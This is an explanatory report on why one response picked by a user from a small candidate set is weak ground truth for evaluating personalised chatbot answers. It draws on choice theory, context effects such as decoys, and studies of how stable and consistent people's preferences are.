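# Why a single user-selected answer makes weak ground truth for evaluating personalised responses

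## Personalised responses, and why evaluators ask users to pick one

A personalised response is an answer that an AI system adapts to one user's needs or preferences, so a good response for one person may be a poor one for another who typed the same question. Most systems that attempt this are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write replies from large amounts of text. Some adapt only to the user's question, while others also use the user history (earlier questions, conversations or actions) or a summary of it, called a profile.

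To test whether a system personalises responses well, evaluators need a ground truth, which is the record they treat as correct and score the system against. They often get one by showing a user several responses and treating the one the user picks as the right answer. The weakness of this method is easy to miss because hardly anyone doubts that the user is the right person to ask.

### Why a general answer key does not fit

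Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, distinguish two kinds of personalisation. A system may imitate how a user writes, as when it drafts an email for them, or it may give the user the information that they in particular need. This report is about the second kind. Salemi and Zamani point out that an answer in mathematics or programming is correct or incorrect, whereas a personalised response may suit one user and not another.

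*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples: a retired person asking about medication, an engineer with a compiler error and a teenager who wants help with a story. All three may use the same assistant but judge it by different standards. One reader finds a long, dense answer tiresome, while another values its completeness. Evaluators can use a general answer key to check part of such a response, for instance whether the dose of the medicine is right, but not whether the explanation suits the person who asked.

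How much the best response depends on the user can be partly measured. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 votes from Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and say which they prefer. They fitted a statistical model of what voters value and used it to predict which of ten language models each user would prefer. Accuracy was the most valued quality of a response, though users differed widely in how much weight they gave it. For 53 per cent of users, the best single model differed from the one that was best for the average user.

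That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because giving each user their personal favourite beat the best overall model in only 55 per cent of predicted comparisons. Choosing a response by the prompt alone did about as well, at 54 per cent, while using both the prompt and the user's tastes reached 65 per cent. These results are predicted from fitted tastes, and no one actually tried all ten models. Still, they suggest that the best response depends on the user and the question jointly, so an answer key with one entry per question fails to account for the user.

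More direct evidence comes from a survey in which many people chose among the same responses. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses apiece. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared responses that leaned towards opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, along with a balanced version. Choices varied widely in every country, with a substantial share of people leaning clearly in each direction. Because the researchers built this contrast into the responses, the survey is better evidence of how far people can differ over an answer than of how often ordinary answers divide them.

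### The procedure, and its appeal

The user types a question, and one or more systems generate several responses, called the candidate set. The user reads them and picks one, called the selected answer. The researchers store the question, the candidates and the pick, usually with an identifier for the user, and can later score systems against this record without the user present.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a clear version of this with 530 participants from 52 countries. At the start of each trial the participant entered one prompt, saw a reply from each of four models, and selected the favourite. The researchers hid the models' names and shuffled their positions on the screen, so that neither reputation nor a fixed place could decide the matter. (Long conversations and further ratings followed, but the opening choice is the procedure in its pure form.)

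In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and used a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", to mark which one they would prefer to receive. The instructions asked for an overall preference and did not suggest that the more personalised response should win. Arena also shows two responses and lets voters declare a tie or call both bad.

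Evaluators ask users to pick one response partly because it is cheap. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for an experiment that took 52 minutes on average, or a little over £10 per person. They collected about 68,000 preference judgements of all kinds, at roughly eight pence in pay for each. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by having 3,603 annotators choose among four responses, and paid much more, between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. Arena doesn't pay its voters, and the public log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* holds nearly 1.8 million votes from less than sixteen months. Picking is also easy for participants, who don't have to explain their choice or write a model answer.

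The better argument for the procedure is that the user judges responses meant for them. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, hold that only the person who wrote a prompt can reliably assess the output, and that bringing the same people back for every study is impractical. Storing an answer from that person is the obvious compromise, because the user judges once and later researchers reuse the judgement. An evaluation then compares other responses with this stored text, which is called a reference answer. The user may have selected it or, as in the tasks that Salemi and colleagues examined, written it.

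Much of the field doesn't ask users for even that one judgement. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Only two included studies with real end users. Eighteen relied on datasets of synthetic users, and 17 used model judges, which are language models that score or compare responses in place of people.

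Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 users of their own personalised research assistant and found nine kinds of error that their model judges had missed, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise. When they asked model judges to predict how satisfied these users would be, no judge did better than always guessing the most common rating. A real user's pick is a considerable improvement on these judges, and any criticism of it has to consider that they are the usual alternative.

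### What the stored pick leaves out

Suppose a woman with an old knee injury asks a chatbot how to start running and sees four responses. The first is a standard nine-week plan with three runs a week. The second alternates walking with short jogs on soft ground and tells her to stop if the knee swells. The third puts six weeks of leg strengthening before the first run, and the fourth is about choosing a race and training on hills. The second and third would both suit her. She picks the second, perhaps because she wants to get outside this week, and the database records it as the right answer to her question.

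The acceptable set is all the responses, shown or not, that would suit this user for this question. Nobody ever observes the full set. For the runner, it contains the second and third responses and an unknown number of others that no system wrote, such as a plan that begins in a swimming pool or a reply that first asks what the injury was.

Scoring responses by their resemblance to the user's pick can lead to two kinds of mistake. A false rejection marks a response in the acceptable set as bad. This happens if a later system recommends strengthening first, much as the third response did, and loses marks for not matching the pick. A false acceptance marks a response outside the acceptable set as good. For example, a system might reproduce the second response almost word for word but drop the warning about swelling, and still score highly because it resembles the pick. The pick itself can also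 be a false acceptance, if none of the four responses suits the user and she settles for the least bad. Arena guards against this with a button for calling both responses bad, which is why Chen and colleagues can separate which answer a voter prefers from whether either is good enough.

Some researchers already ask directly which replies are acceptable. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a remembered preference should shape an answer, two annotators checked a sample of the material by selecting every acceptable reply. They could also select none, which was recorded separately from being unsure. Their labels cover only the replies they were shown, not every reply that would be acceptable.

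Salemi and Zamani (2025) make two objections to using users' picks as ground truth in *LaMP-QA*, a benchmark for personalised question answering. The first is that the selected answer is one sample from a wider range of responses that would have suited the user, most of which the user never saw. Their later paper on language feedback applies the point to training, describing a stored ground-truth output as "only one of many potentially acceptable responses". Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can choose only between an apple and a banana, so the choice does not show what they want. Zhang and colleagues also note that candidate sets typically contain four responses at most.

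The other objection is that a single annotation session gives the system little history to work with. A personalised response to the runner depends on knowing about her knee, which her question does not mention. A system could learn of the injury from her history, perhaps from questions about knee pain that she asked last winter. In one session she can type a question and pick a response, but she can hardly supply months of earlier questions. Kirk and colleagues had some history of this kind because 530 of the 1,500 participants in a study two years earlier took part again.

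The two objections are independent. Even with a complete list of everything the runner would accept, a system would have no way to find out about her knee, and a rich history would not turn one pick into such a list. Both objections are compatible with the user being the best judge. Salemi and Zamani call the person who asked the question the most reliable evaluator, but they object that a pick preserves so little of that person's judgement.

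### Three uses of a pick

How much this matters depends on what researchers do with the picks, and they do three things that are easy to confuse.

Researchers may train a model on users' picks, making responses like the preferred ones more likely and responses like the rejected ones less likely. Kirk and colleagues trained two of their four models this way, using preferences that participants had expressed in the earlier study. A model can learn something useful from many thousands of picks even if individual picks are unreliable. But testing whether it has learned to personalise requires a ground truth.

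Researchers may also use these choices to rank systems by their average performance across users. When Kirk and colleagues counted the opening choices, the model fine-tuned (further trained) on each participant's own preferences won 31.8 per cent of the time, the one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5 per cent, the unmodified model 22.0 per cent, and a model given a written description of the user 17.7 per cent. Random choice would give each 25 per cent. Arena's public leaderboard also ranks systems by users' choices, on a larger scale. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for such votes, gives every system a score. If two systems have scores s and t, the first wins with probability e^s / (e^s + e^t). The calculation does not use the voter's identity, which is not even available in the Arena data used for *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026).

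The most demanding use treats a user's pick as the right answer to that user's question. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a model scores each response, and its accuracy for a user is the share of that user's test pairs in which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The researchers then average this accuracy over users. Each user's accuracy can rest on only a few pairs. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which draws test pairs from the earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, the median user has 15 test pairs, so a single pair changes that user's accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

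Only two uses of the pick, ranking and the scoring of single answers, treat it as ground truth. The objections are much stronger against scoring single answers. Accidents of individual choice tend to cancel out over thousands of users, provided that they do not all lean the same way, but they cannot cancel out on one question.

An experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows that a method can closely reproduce a leaderboard and still be wrong about most individuals' favourites. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the part of each participant, read the participant's four conversations, and rank the models. The strengths estimated from the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the human rankings, although a high correlation is not hard to reach with only four systems, and the simulation still swapped the top two. On single trials, the simulation identified the participant's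 favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given in the same trial, agreed on the favourite in 68.8 per cent of cases.

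## What one choice among several responses reveals

When the runner with the old knee injury picks the walk-and-jog plan, a researcher learns that she preferred it to each of the other three responses on this occasion. Four responses form six pairs, so her pick settles three and leaves three open. The researcher can't tell, for example, whether she preferred the strengthening plan or the hill training. In general, a pick from k responses settles k − 1 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The share left open grows with the number of responses, and a pick from eight settles only seven of 28 pairs.

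The researcher also cannot work out which of the four responses would have suited her. Each one either would or would not have suited her, so there are 16 possible combinations. If we assume that she always picks a suitable response when there is one, her choice of the walk-and-jog plan rules out the seven combinations in which that plan does not suit her but another response does. Nine remain, including the one in which all four would have suited her and the one in which none would.

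The database entry also omits her reason. It would be the same whether she liked the soft ground, the warning about swelling or the shorter text. The reason matters when a system has to answer her next question, because a preference for short answers would still apply if she asked about income tax, while a preference for soft ground would not.

### Luce's model of choice

All this takes for granted that she picks the response she values most. Choice theorists usually assume something weaker, namely that the more she values a response, the more likely she is to pick it. In the standard model, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, each response has a utility u, a number for how much the user values it. The probability that she picks response a from a set of k is

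P(a) = exp(u_a) / [exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_k)]

where exp(u) means e raised to the power u. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that leaderboards use. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, apply the same formula to reward models, which are programs that learn from people's choices to score responses. In the personalised versions, the score depends on the user as well as on the question and the response.

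The randomness can be pictured as noise in the user's impressions. Each time she chooses, a random disturbance raises or lowers the utility of each response, and she takes the one with the highest total. Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that if the disturbances are independent and all follow the same distribution, only double exponential distributions reproduce Luce's formula for sets of three as well as pairs. The simplest of these has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a gap of 0.1 between two utilities is small compared with the noise.

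Suppose the runner's utilities are those in the second column below. The last two columns show what happens after subtracting 5 from each.

| Response | Utility | Share of picks | Utility minus 5 | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and jog | 2.0 | 43% | −3.0 | 43% |
| Strengthening first | 1.9 | 39% | −3.1 | 39% |
| Nine-week plan | 1.0 | 16% | −4.0 | 16% |
| Races and hills | −1.0 | 2% | −6.0 | 2% |

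She values the strengthening plan almost as much as the walk-and-jog plan, yet she doesn't pick it 61 per cent of the time. She picks even her favourite less than half the time. An evaluator who stores one pick as the right answer therefore has a 39 per cent chance of storing the runner-up. Whichever of the two plans she picks, the record marks the other as rejected, just as it does the advice on hills.

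Researchers could estimate these utilities if she chose from the same set many times, as participants do in repeat-choice studies, but they cannot estimate them from one pick. The utilities that best fit a single pick put the winner infinitely far ahead of the rest, because that would make the observed choice certain. To fit a usable model, researchers have to pool picks across questions or users, so the resulting estimates are no longer based on this one choice alone.

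The last two columns show a problem that pooling does not solve. Subtracting 5 from every utility multiplies every exponential by the same factor, e^−5, which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Yellott states the general result that choice probabilities determine such utilities only up to an added constant. Suppose the runner would be content with any response whose utility is above zero. With the original numbers, three of the four responses would satisfy her. After the subtraction, none would, and she would be picking the least bad. Her picks have the same probabilities in both cases, so a million more choices among these four responses would not show which case holds. That would take a different question, such as whether any of the four is good enough.

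### Responses the user never saw

A short calculation gives a sense of how much Salemi and Zamani's objection about unseen responses could matter. Suppose a certain kind of response, such as a plan that begins in a swimming pool, makes up a share p of what the generator would write for the runner's question. A single response is of some other kind with probability 1 − p, and k independent responses are all of other kinds with probability (1 − p)^k. The set therefore contains at least one pool plan with probability

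1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1 and k = 4, the chance that she sees a pool plan is 34 per cent. About two times in three she cannot pick one, however well it would suit her knee, because none is shown. Eight responses would raise the chance to 57 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent would take 22, which is a lot to read. If pool plans made up only 2 per cent of the output, a set of four would include one 8 per cent of the time.

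The probability that she sees a response multiplies with the probability that she then picks it. If the pool plan has a utility of 2.0 for her and the other three responses have utilities of 1.9, 1.0 and −1.0, she picks the pool plan 43 per cent of the time when she sees it. She sees it only 34 per cent of the time, so her favourite kind of response becomes the stored answer in roughly 15 per cent of sessions.

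*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that small sets leave out good candidates. Zollo and colleagues collected responses from eight strong language models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, then simulated 1,000 users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. On roughly 60 per cent of the test prompts, at least five of the eight responses were some simulated user's favourite, so any set of four would have left out at least one user's favourite. This figure does not estimate how often real users miss out, because the users were simulated and a response counted as a favourite if even one of the 1,000 ranked it first. Zollo and colleagues also conclude that there are too many possible responses to explore through one user's interactions, which would hold for real users as well.

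The formula assumes independent responses, so near-identical candidates reduce the chance of seeing a pool plan. If a set of four is really two pairs of near-copies, it contains only two independent responses, and the chance falls from 34 to 19 per cent. Even independent responses can lack variety if the generator mostly produces one kind of plan. If 70 per cent of its responses are walk-and-jog plans and three other kinds make up 10 per cent each, almost a quarter of its four-response sets contain only walk-and-jog plans. The runner's pick from such a set may reflect wording, length or small details, but it cannot show a preference for another approach.

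Studies disagree about how similar real candidate responses are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports striking overlaps between responses to open-ended requests. Two Qwen models wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Models from different developers also overlapped, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o using some of the same phrases to describe phone cases, so using several models does not guarantee variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) challenges the broader claim. The earlier paper found that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, but the reanalysis found one dominant image and many distinct, rarer ones. It also found that 20 to 32 per cent of response pairs with different ideas scored above the similarity level that the earlier paper had treated as convergence.

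The disagreement matters less than it might seem when the user sees only four responses. If the response that suits her lies in a long tail of rare ideas, p is small, so the generator can write that response but will seldom include it among the four.

Zhang and colleagues found that many training methods struggle to learn people's differing preferences from existing datasets because the candidate responses are too alike. They propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes a similar one less likely to be included. They do this through the prompt, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* also found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity. In the 70-10-10-10 example, a version that allowed no repeats would show the runner all four kinds every time. She would gain a lot for very little extra reading, though she still couldn't pick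 a kind that the generator never writes.

### How the other candidates change the pick

Under Luce's formula, the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the set. Dividing P(a) by P(b) cancels the sums and leaves exp(u_a − u_b), which involves no third response. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It would allow a researcher to treat a pick from four responses as three separate pairwise comparisons, each with the same odds as if the user had seen only that pair.

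The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's model in 1960 with an example that Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. A music lover prefers a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony to one of the Debussy quartet. When a second recording of the Eighth becomes available, by the same orchestra under another conductor, the two Beethoven recordings split the choices that one used to get, and the Debussy becomes the most likely pick. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), who use two buses and a train instead, say that Debreu identified the model's main shortcoming.

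The same could easily happen to the runner. Suppose that, between the walk-and-jog plan and the strengthening plan, she would pick walk-and-jog 60 per cent of the time. A reworded copy of the walk-and-jog plan joins the set. Luce's formula preserves the odds of three to two, so each walk-and-jog plan should get 37.5 per cent of her picks and the strengthening plan 25. More plausibly, the two copies share the 60 per cent between them and the strengthening plan keeps its 40, which makes it the likeliest single pick although her needs have not changed. Near-copies thus do harm twice over, by crowding out other kinds of response and by splitting the choices for their own kind. (Copying does no harm in Luce's model if it is even. In Yellott's example, a person offered one coffee, one tea and one milk should be as likely to take coffee as a person offered several identical cups of each.)

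Debreu's story is a thought experiment, and researchers need to be careful when they look for the same pattern in pooled data. Rieskamp and colleagues explain that a new cheap car can take its buyers mostly from an existing cheap car because some people care about price and others about comfort. The market then violates independence even though each buyer's tastes are fixed. For a single person, they describe the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, in which the person focuses on one feature at random, rules out the options that lack it, and repeats the process. If the runner thinks first of getting outside, both walk-and-jog plans remain and she has to choose between them. If she thinks first of building up the leg, only the strengthening plan remains, so she chooses it.

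Another violation is that adding an option hardly anyone wants can change how people choose between the others. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, given two facts about each option. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while its rival cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The added decoy might cost $1.80 and have a rating of 40, making it plainly worse than the cheaper beer but not plainly worse than the more expensive one. Students picked decoys only about 2 per cent of the time. Still, in comparisons between different groups of students, a decoy raised the share choosing the option it resembled by an average of 9.2 percentage points. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys,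 the effect was much smaller, with that option's share at 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller effect to students repeating their earlier answers.

Luce's formula cannot produce a decoy effect, because adding an option increases the denominator and so lowers every other option's share. It is less certain whether decoys matter much among chatbot responses. Huber and colleagues expected a plainly worse option to be harder to recognise when there are more alternatives or features to compare, and a long text has many features. A decoy could still arise naturally, for instance when a weaker model writes a less detailed version of a stronger model's answer in the same set.

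In the compromise effect, adding a third option can change what people choose even if that option isn't bad. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were roughly indifferent between cameras when they saw two at a time. When they saw a basic, a mid-range and an expensive camera together, they chose the mid-range one more often than either extreme. A user might similarly choose a medium-length answer because the other two are terse and exhaustive, and an evaluator who recorded only the choice would treat it as a preference for medium length.

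These effects weaken the inference from "she picked this one out of four" to "she prefers this one to each of the others". Any of those comparisons might have gone the other way in a different set. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) examines the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's choices. Its standard algorithms assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the paper shows that they can reward responses at odds with people's preferences, for example after a seemingly harmless switch from pairs to longer lists.

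Evaluators can test for this problem directly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for model judges in which the judge sees responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions, and the researchers count how often the order of A and B flips. The same design would work with people if they ranked the responses, because picking only C or D would not show how they order A and B. Evaluators who don't run such a test can still choose carefully which responses to show together. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, violations of independence are less common when the options are all equally similar or equally easy to tell apart, and decoy effects are unlikely once the obviously deficient options are removed. Four unfiltered samples from one generator are not guaranteed to meet either condition.

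### Choices compared with ratings

Choices are usually defended as actions, whereas ratings are only statements. The runner can give all four plans eight out of ten without much thought, but to pick one she has to pass over three others. She also doesn't need to decide what an eight means or use the scale the way other users do. This defence has some merit, because what people say and what they choose can conflict. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. Researchers have not settled which method is better, though many prefer choices.

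The defence gives good reason to take the k − 1 comparisons seriously as a record of what the user preferred in that set. But even a sincere pick does not rank the losing responses, show why she chose the winner, or show how she would judge a response she never saw.

Real stakes don't remove the influence of the other options either. In an experiment by Jerome Busemeyer that Rieskamp and colleagues review, participants received money according to how their gambles turned out, yet which gamble they took more often depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a certain loss of one cent, they took a low-risk gamble 75 per cent of the time and a high-risk gamble 56 per cent of the time. When it was a certain gain of one cent, they took the low-risk gamble 30 per cent of the time and the high-risk one 50 per cent.

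A user's choice can show that the winning response was good enough only if the user was free to reject every option. A customer who buys a pair of running shoes could have left the shop without any, so the purchase shows that she preferred the shoes at that price to no shoes. An annotator who must pick one of four responses cannot reject them all. Her pick is also rather weak evidence because she does not have to follow the plan. If she had trained on it for six weeks, that would be much better evidence that she found the plan acceptable, though it would not show how she would have done training in the pool instead.

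## Whether a user's choice is stable

The runner who picked the walk-and-jog plan on Monday might pick the strengthening plan if she saw the same responses on Thursday. Luce's model allows for such reversals, but researchers can only learn how common they are by showing people the same responses again.

### The same pairs after three days

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, they judged the same stored pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent), counting slight and strong preferences alike.

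Participants preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 per cent) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent) when they had first called it "slightly better". In response, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" verdict. Weak preferences plausibly flip more often, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

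To see what 68 per cent implies for a single pick, suppose that a user has a fixed preference between two responses and reports the wrong one with probability e, independently in each session. She gives the same answer twice if she is right both times or wrong both times, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

which gives e = 0.20. One stored pick in five would then name the response that the user likes less. (Some of the 24 disagreements may be milder than that, because participants could also answer "about the same", and the paper does not separate those answers from outright reversals.)

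With so few people, the estimate is very rough. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for agreement would run from about 57 to 77 per cent, and e could lie between 0.13 and 0.32. But each person contributed seven or eight comparisons on average, so one hasty participant can make several of them unreliable. If outcomes from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the interval for agreement widens to roughly 54 to 82 per cent, and the range for e to between 0.10 and 0.35.

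Ordinary picks may well be less stable than these. For each participant, a language model had screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences related to the user's memories, and people probably waver more between similar responses. Some participants may also have remembered their first answers, as Huber and colleagues suspected of their students, which would make their picks look more stable. Choosing among four responses leaves more room for change than choosing between two. Given the shares of picks calculated earlier, the runner would repeat her pick only 36 per cent of the time.

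The paper makes its reward model look better than it is by describing the model's accuracy of 72.8 per cent as approaching the 73.9 per cent rate at which users agree with themselves. When a user judges twice, both answers can contain error, whereas a prediction of her true preference would disagree with her pick only when the pick was wrong. Under the same assumptions as before, 73.9 per cent agreement means that about 15 per cent of picks are wrong, so a model that always predicted the user's true preference would match about 85 per cent of picks.

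### Even error or coin tosses

The estimate of 0.20 assumes that users err equally often on every pair. Users would also agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time if they had a firm preference on 36 per cent of pairs, which they always reported, and chose at random on the other 64 per cent. They would then agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second. The same rate of agreement could therefore mean either that every pair has a right answer that users sometimes miss, or that almost two thirds of the pairs have no right answer.

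A third session would not distinguish these cases, because all three answers would match 52 per cent of the time in both. With four sessions, all the answers would match 41 per cent of the time if every user errs at the same rate, and 44 per cent if some users choose at random. Only a very large study could detect that difference, so researchers need other evidence about whether a user has a preference.

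Time is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings and rankings within a single trial, and the two matched no more often than these picks did after three days. Ratings and hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription agreed on the top model in 72.3 per cent of cases.

Users' general preferences may be much steadier than their individual picks. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, and 92.0 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, approving an old statement is easier than producing it again, and 46.8 per cent made edits, mostly small ones. Still, the runner could want cautious, practical advice for years and waver between two plans that both provide it.

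Judgements of quality can also be very consistent. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI responses in many languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the order of the two responses swapped. Human evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time on average. However, they were judging which response was better, not which one suited their own needs. Some responses also contained gibberish or invented facts, which probably made the verdicts easier to repeat.

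### Choices that the researcher swapped

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a researcher replaces their choice with the option they rejected. Psychologists first demonstrated the failure to notice, known as choice blindness, with photographs of faces.

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Participants saw both responses side by side and picked the better one. For ten of the 20 pairs, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. The page left out the A and B labels and the other response, so participants had to rely on memory.

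The 50 participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the devil. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

These people may still have had real preferences. Nobody tested this by asking them to choose again. The runner could pick the walk-and-jog plan every time she sees both plans and still not notice when the page shows the other one a second later. To notice the swap, she would have to remember the texts, but she can have a stable preference without remembering them. Wu lists test-retest stability as a subject for future work.

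The justifications also suggest that the original choice often left a trace. In 69 of the 200 swap trials, the reasons fitted the response that the participant had really chosen, although the participant reported no swap. In 42 they fitted the substituted response, and in 71 they were too vague to fit either. (Language models did this sorting, with manual checks.)

Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured pupil dilation to find out whether people detect swaps without mentioning them, and Wu accepts that such work points to some hidden awareness. In an experiment with faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants flagged only 16.9 per cent of swaps immediately, but 24 of the 32 had reported something wrong by the time the researchers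 had asked about general problems with the task. Detection also varies between tasks. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants caught 40.5 per cent of the changes researchers made to their earlier ratings.

The participants in Wu's experiment also had no use for the answers, because they were judging other people's conversations. The runner has a knee to protect, so has more reason to notice which plan is on the screen. It is unknown whether this would make a large difference, but the 91 per cent figure should not be applied to users judging answers to their own questions.

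Wu cites earlier studies in which swaps influenced people's later choices. That is better evidence that preferences can change, but the cause was false feedback, which users don't get in an ordinary evaluation. The clearer lesson for evaluators is that a written reason is weak evidence that a pick reflects a settled preference, because a user who can give sensible reasons for a choice she never made can also give them for one she made almost at random.

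### No view, a view made on the spot, or a careless answer

An answer can be unstable for several reasons, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to tell them apart. It draws on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time.

Someone with no settled view may answer simply because the form requires an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, and their check is to repeat the same item later. For an annotator a, temporal consistency is

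Temp_a = repeated items with the same answer / all repeated items

With two options, choosing at random would give an agreement rate near 0.5 between repeated answers. For ratings from 0 to 100, two answers can count as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other.

Other people weigh real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the situation. The runner might choose the walk-and-jog plan after asking how to start running and the strengthening plan after asking how to run without hurting her knee. This is a constructed preference. Researchers can check for it by measuring framing consistency, the share of answers that stay the same when they reword an item without changing its meaning. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings they examined for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points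 out of 100.

Careless answers come from people who skim, misunderstand the task or take the first acceptable option. The check for carelessness is order consistency, the share of cases in which people choose the same response after the order of the two responses is swapped. A fourth measure, cross-item consistency, is the correlation between a person's answers to different items about the same value. If it is low, the person may have no coherent position on that value, even if each answer is stable.

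In practice, the checks separate the causes less neatly. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the earlier study whose participants Kirk and colleagues invited back, and found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including a polite reply to "Hello" that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four looked careless, such as ratings of 47 and then 1 for a response that only repeated the question. The remaining case seemed to reflect a real but unformed view.

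All 44 cases failed the temporal check. The researchers sorted them by judging the content, for example by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. Their comparison held the prompt, the response and the model fixed, but not the other responses on the screen. Participants in that study rated up to four opening responses together, so the greeting may have been rated 100 beside poor replies and 10 beside better ones. In that case the difference would come from the other responses, and the person might still have had a clear preference.

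Judging whether one person's choices are stable takes many repeated pairs. Someone who tosses a coin on every pair will match their earlier answers on at least six of eight pairs about one time in seven, so the ten participants' results cannot show which of them had settled preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeats also cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding. A person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can give the same answers each time even if the evaluator meant something else.

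### What asking again can repair

Repeating the comparison works well against random error. If a user has an independent 20 per cent chance of error in each session, the response she chooses in most of three sessions is her real favourite 90 per cent of the time, and five sessions raise this to 94 per cent. A majority produces a winner even if she has no preference, so evaluators should record how often she chose each response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one response in 75 per cent of contexts can be a usable weak preference, but a record of the winner alone would not show that it was weak.

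Asking more people is not a substitute, because even a reliable average of strangers' ratings is little evidence of what the runner needs. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares ratings of the same responses as text and as audio, found that the average of about nine raters was fairly reliable for both.

Repeating the choice is also a poor check when the display biases the user in the same direction each time. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants gave the top rank to the model in the last of four positions in 28.6 per cent of trials, against 25 per cent expected by chance. Shuffling the positions evens out this small bias across models, but it can still affect any single pick. *Same Words, Different Judgments* notes that varying the order can increase disagreement between individuals even as it corrects the overall result.

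Evaluators can only expose such a bias in one user's choices by changing the arrangement when they ask again. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this for similarity ratings. It repeated pairs in reversed order after a delay and found that annotators remained highly consistent.

Length is harder to deal with because it is a property of the response itself. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Some users surely wanted the extra detail, while others may have taken length as a sign of quality. Both groups would pick the longer response again however the responses were arranged.

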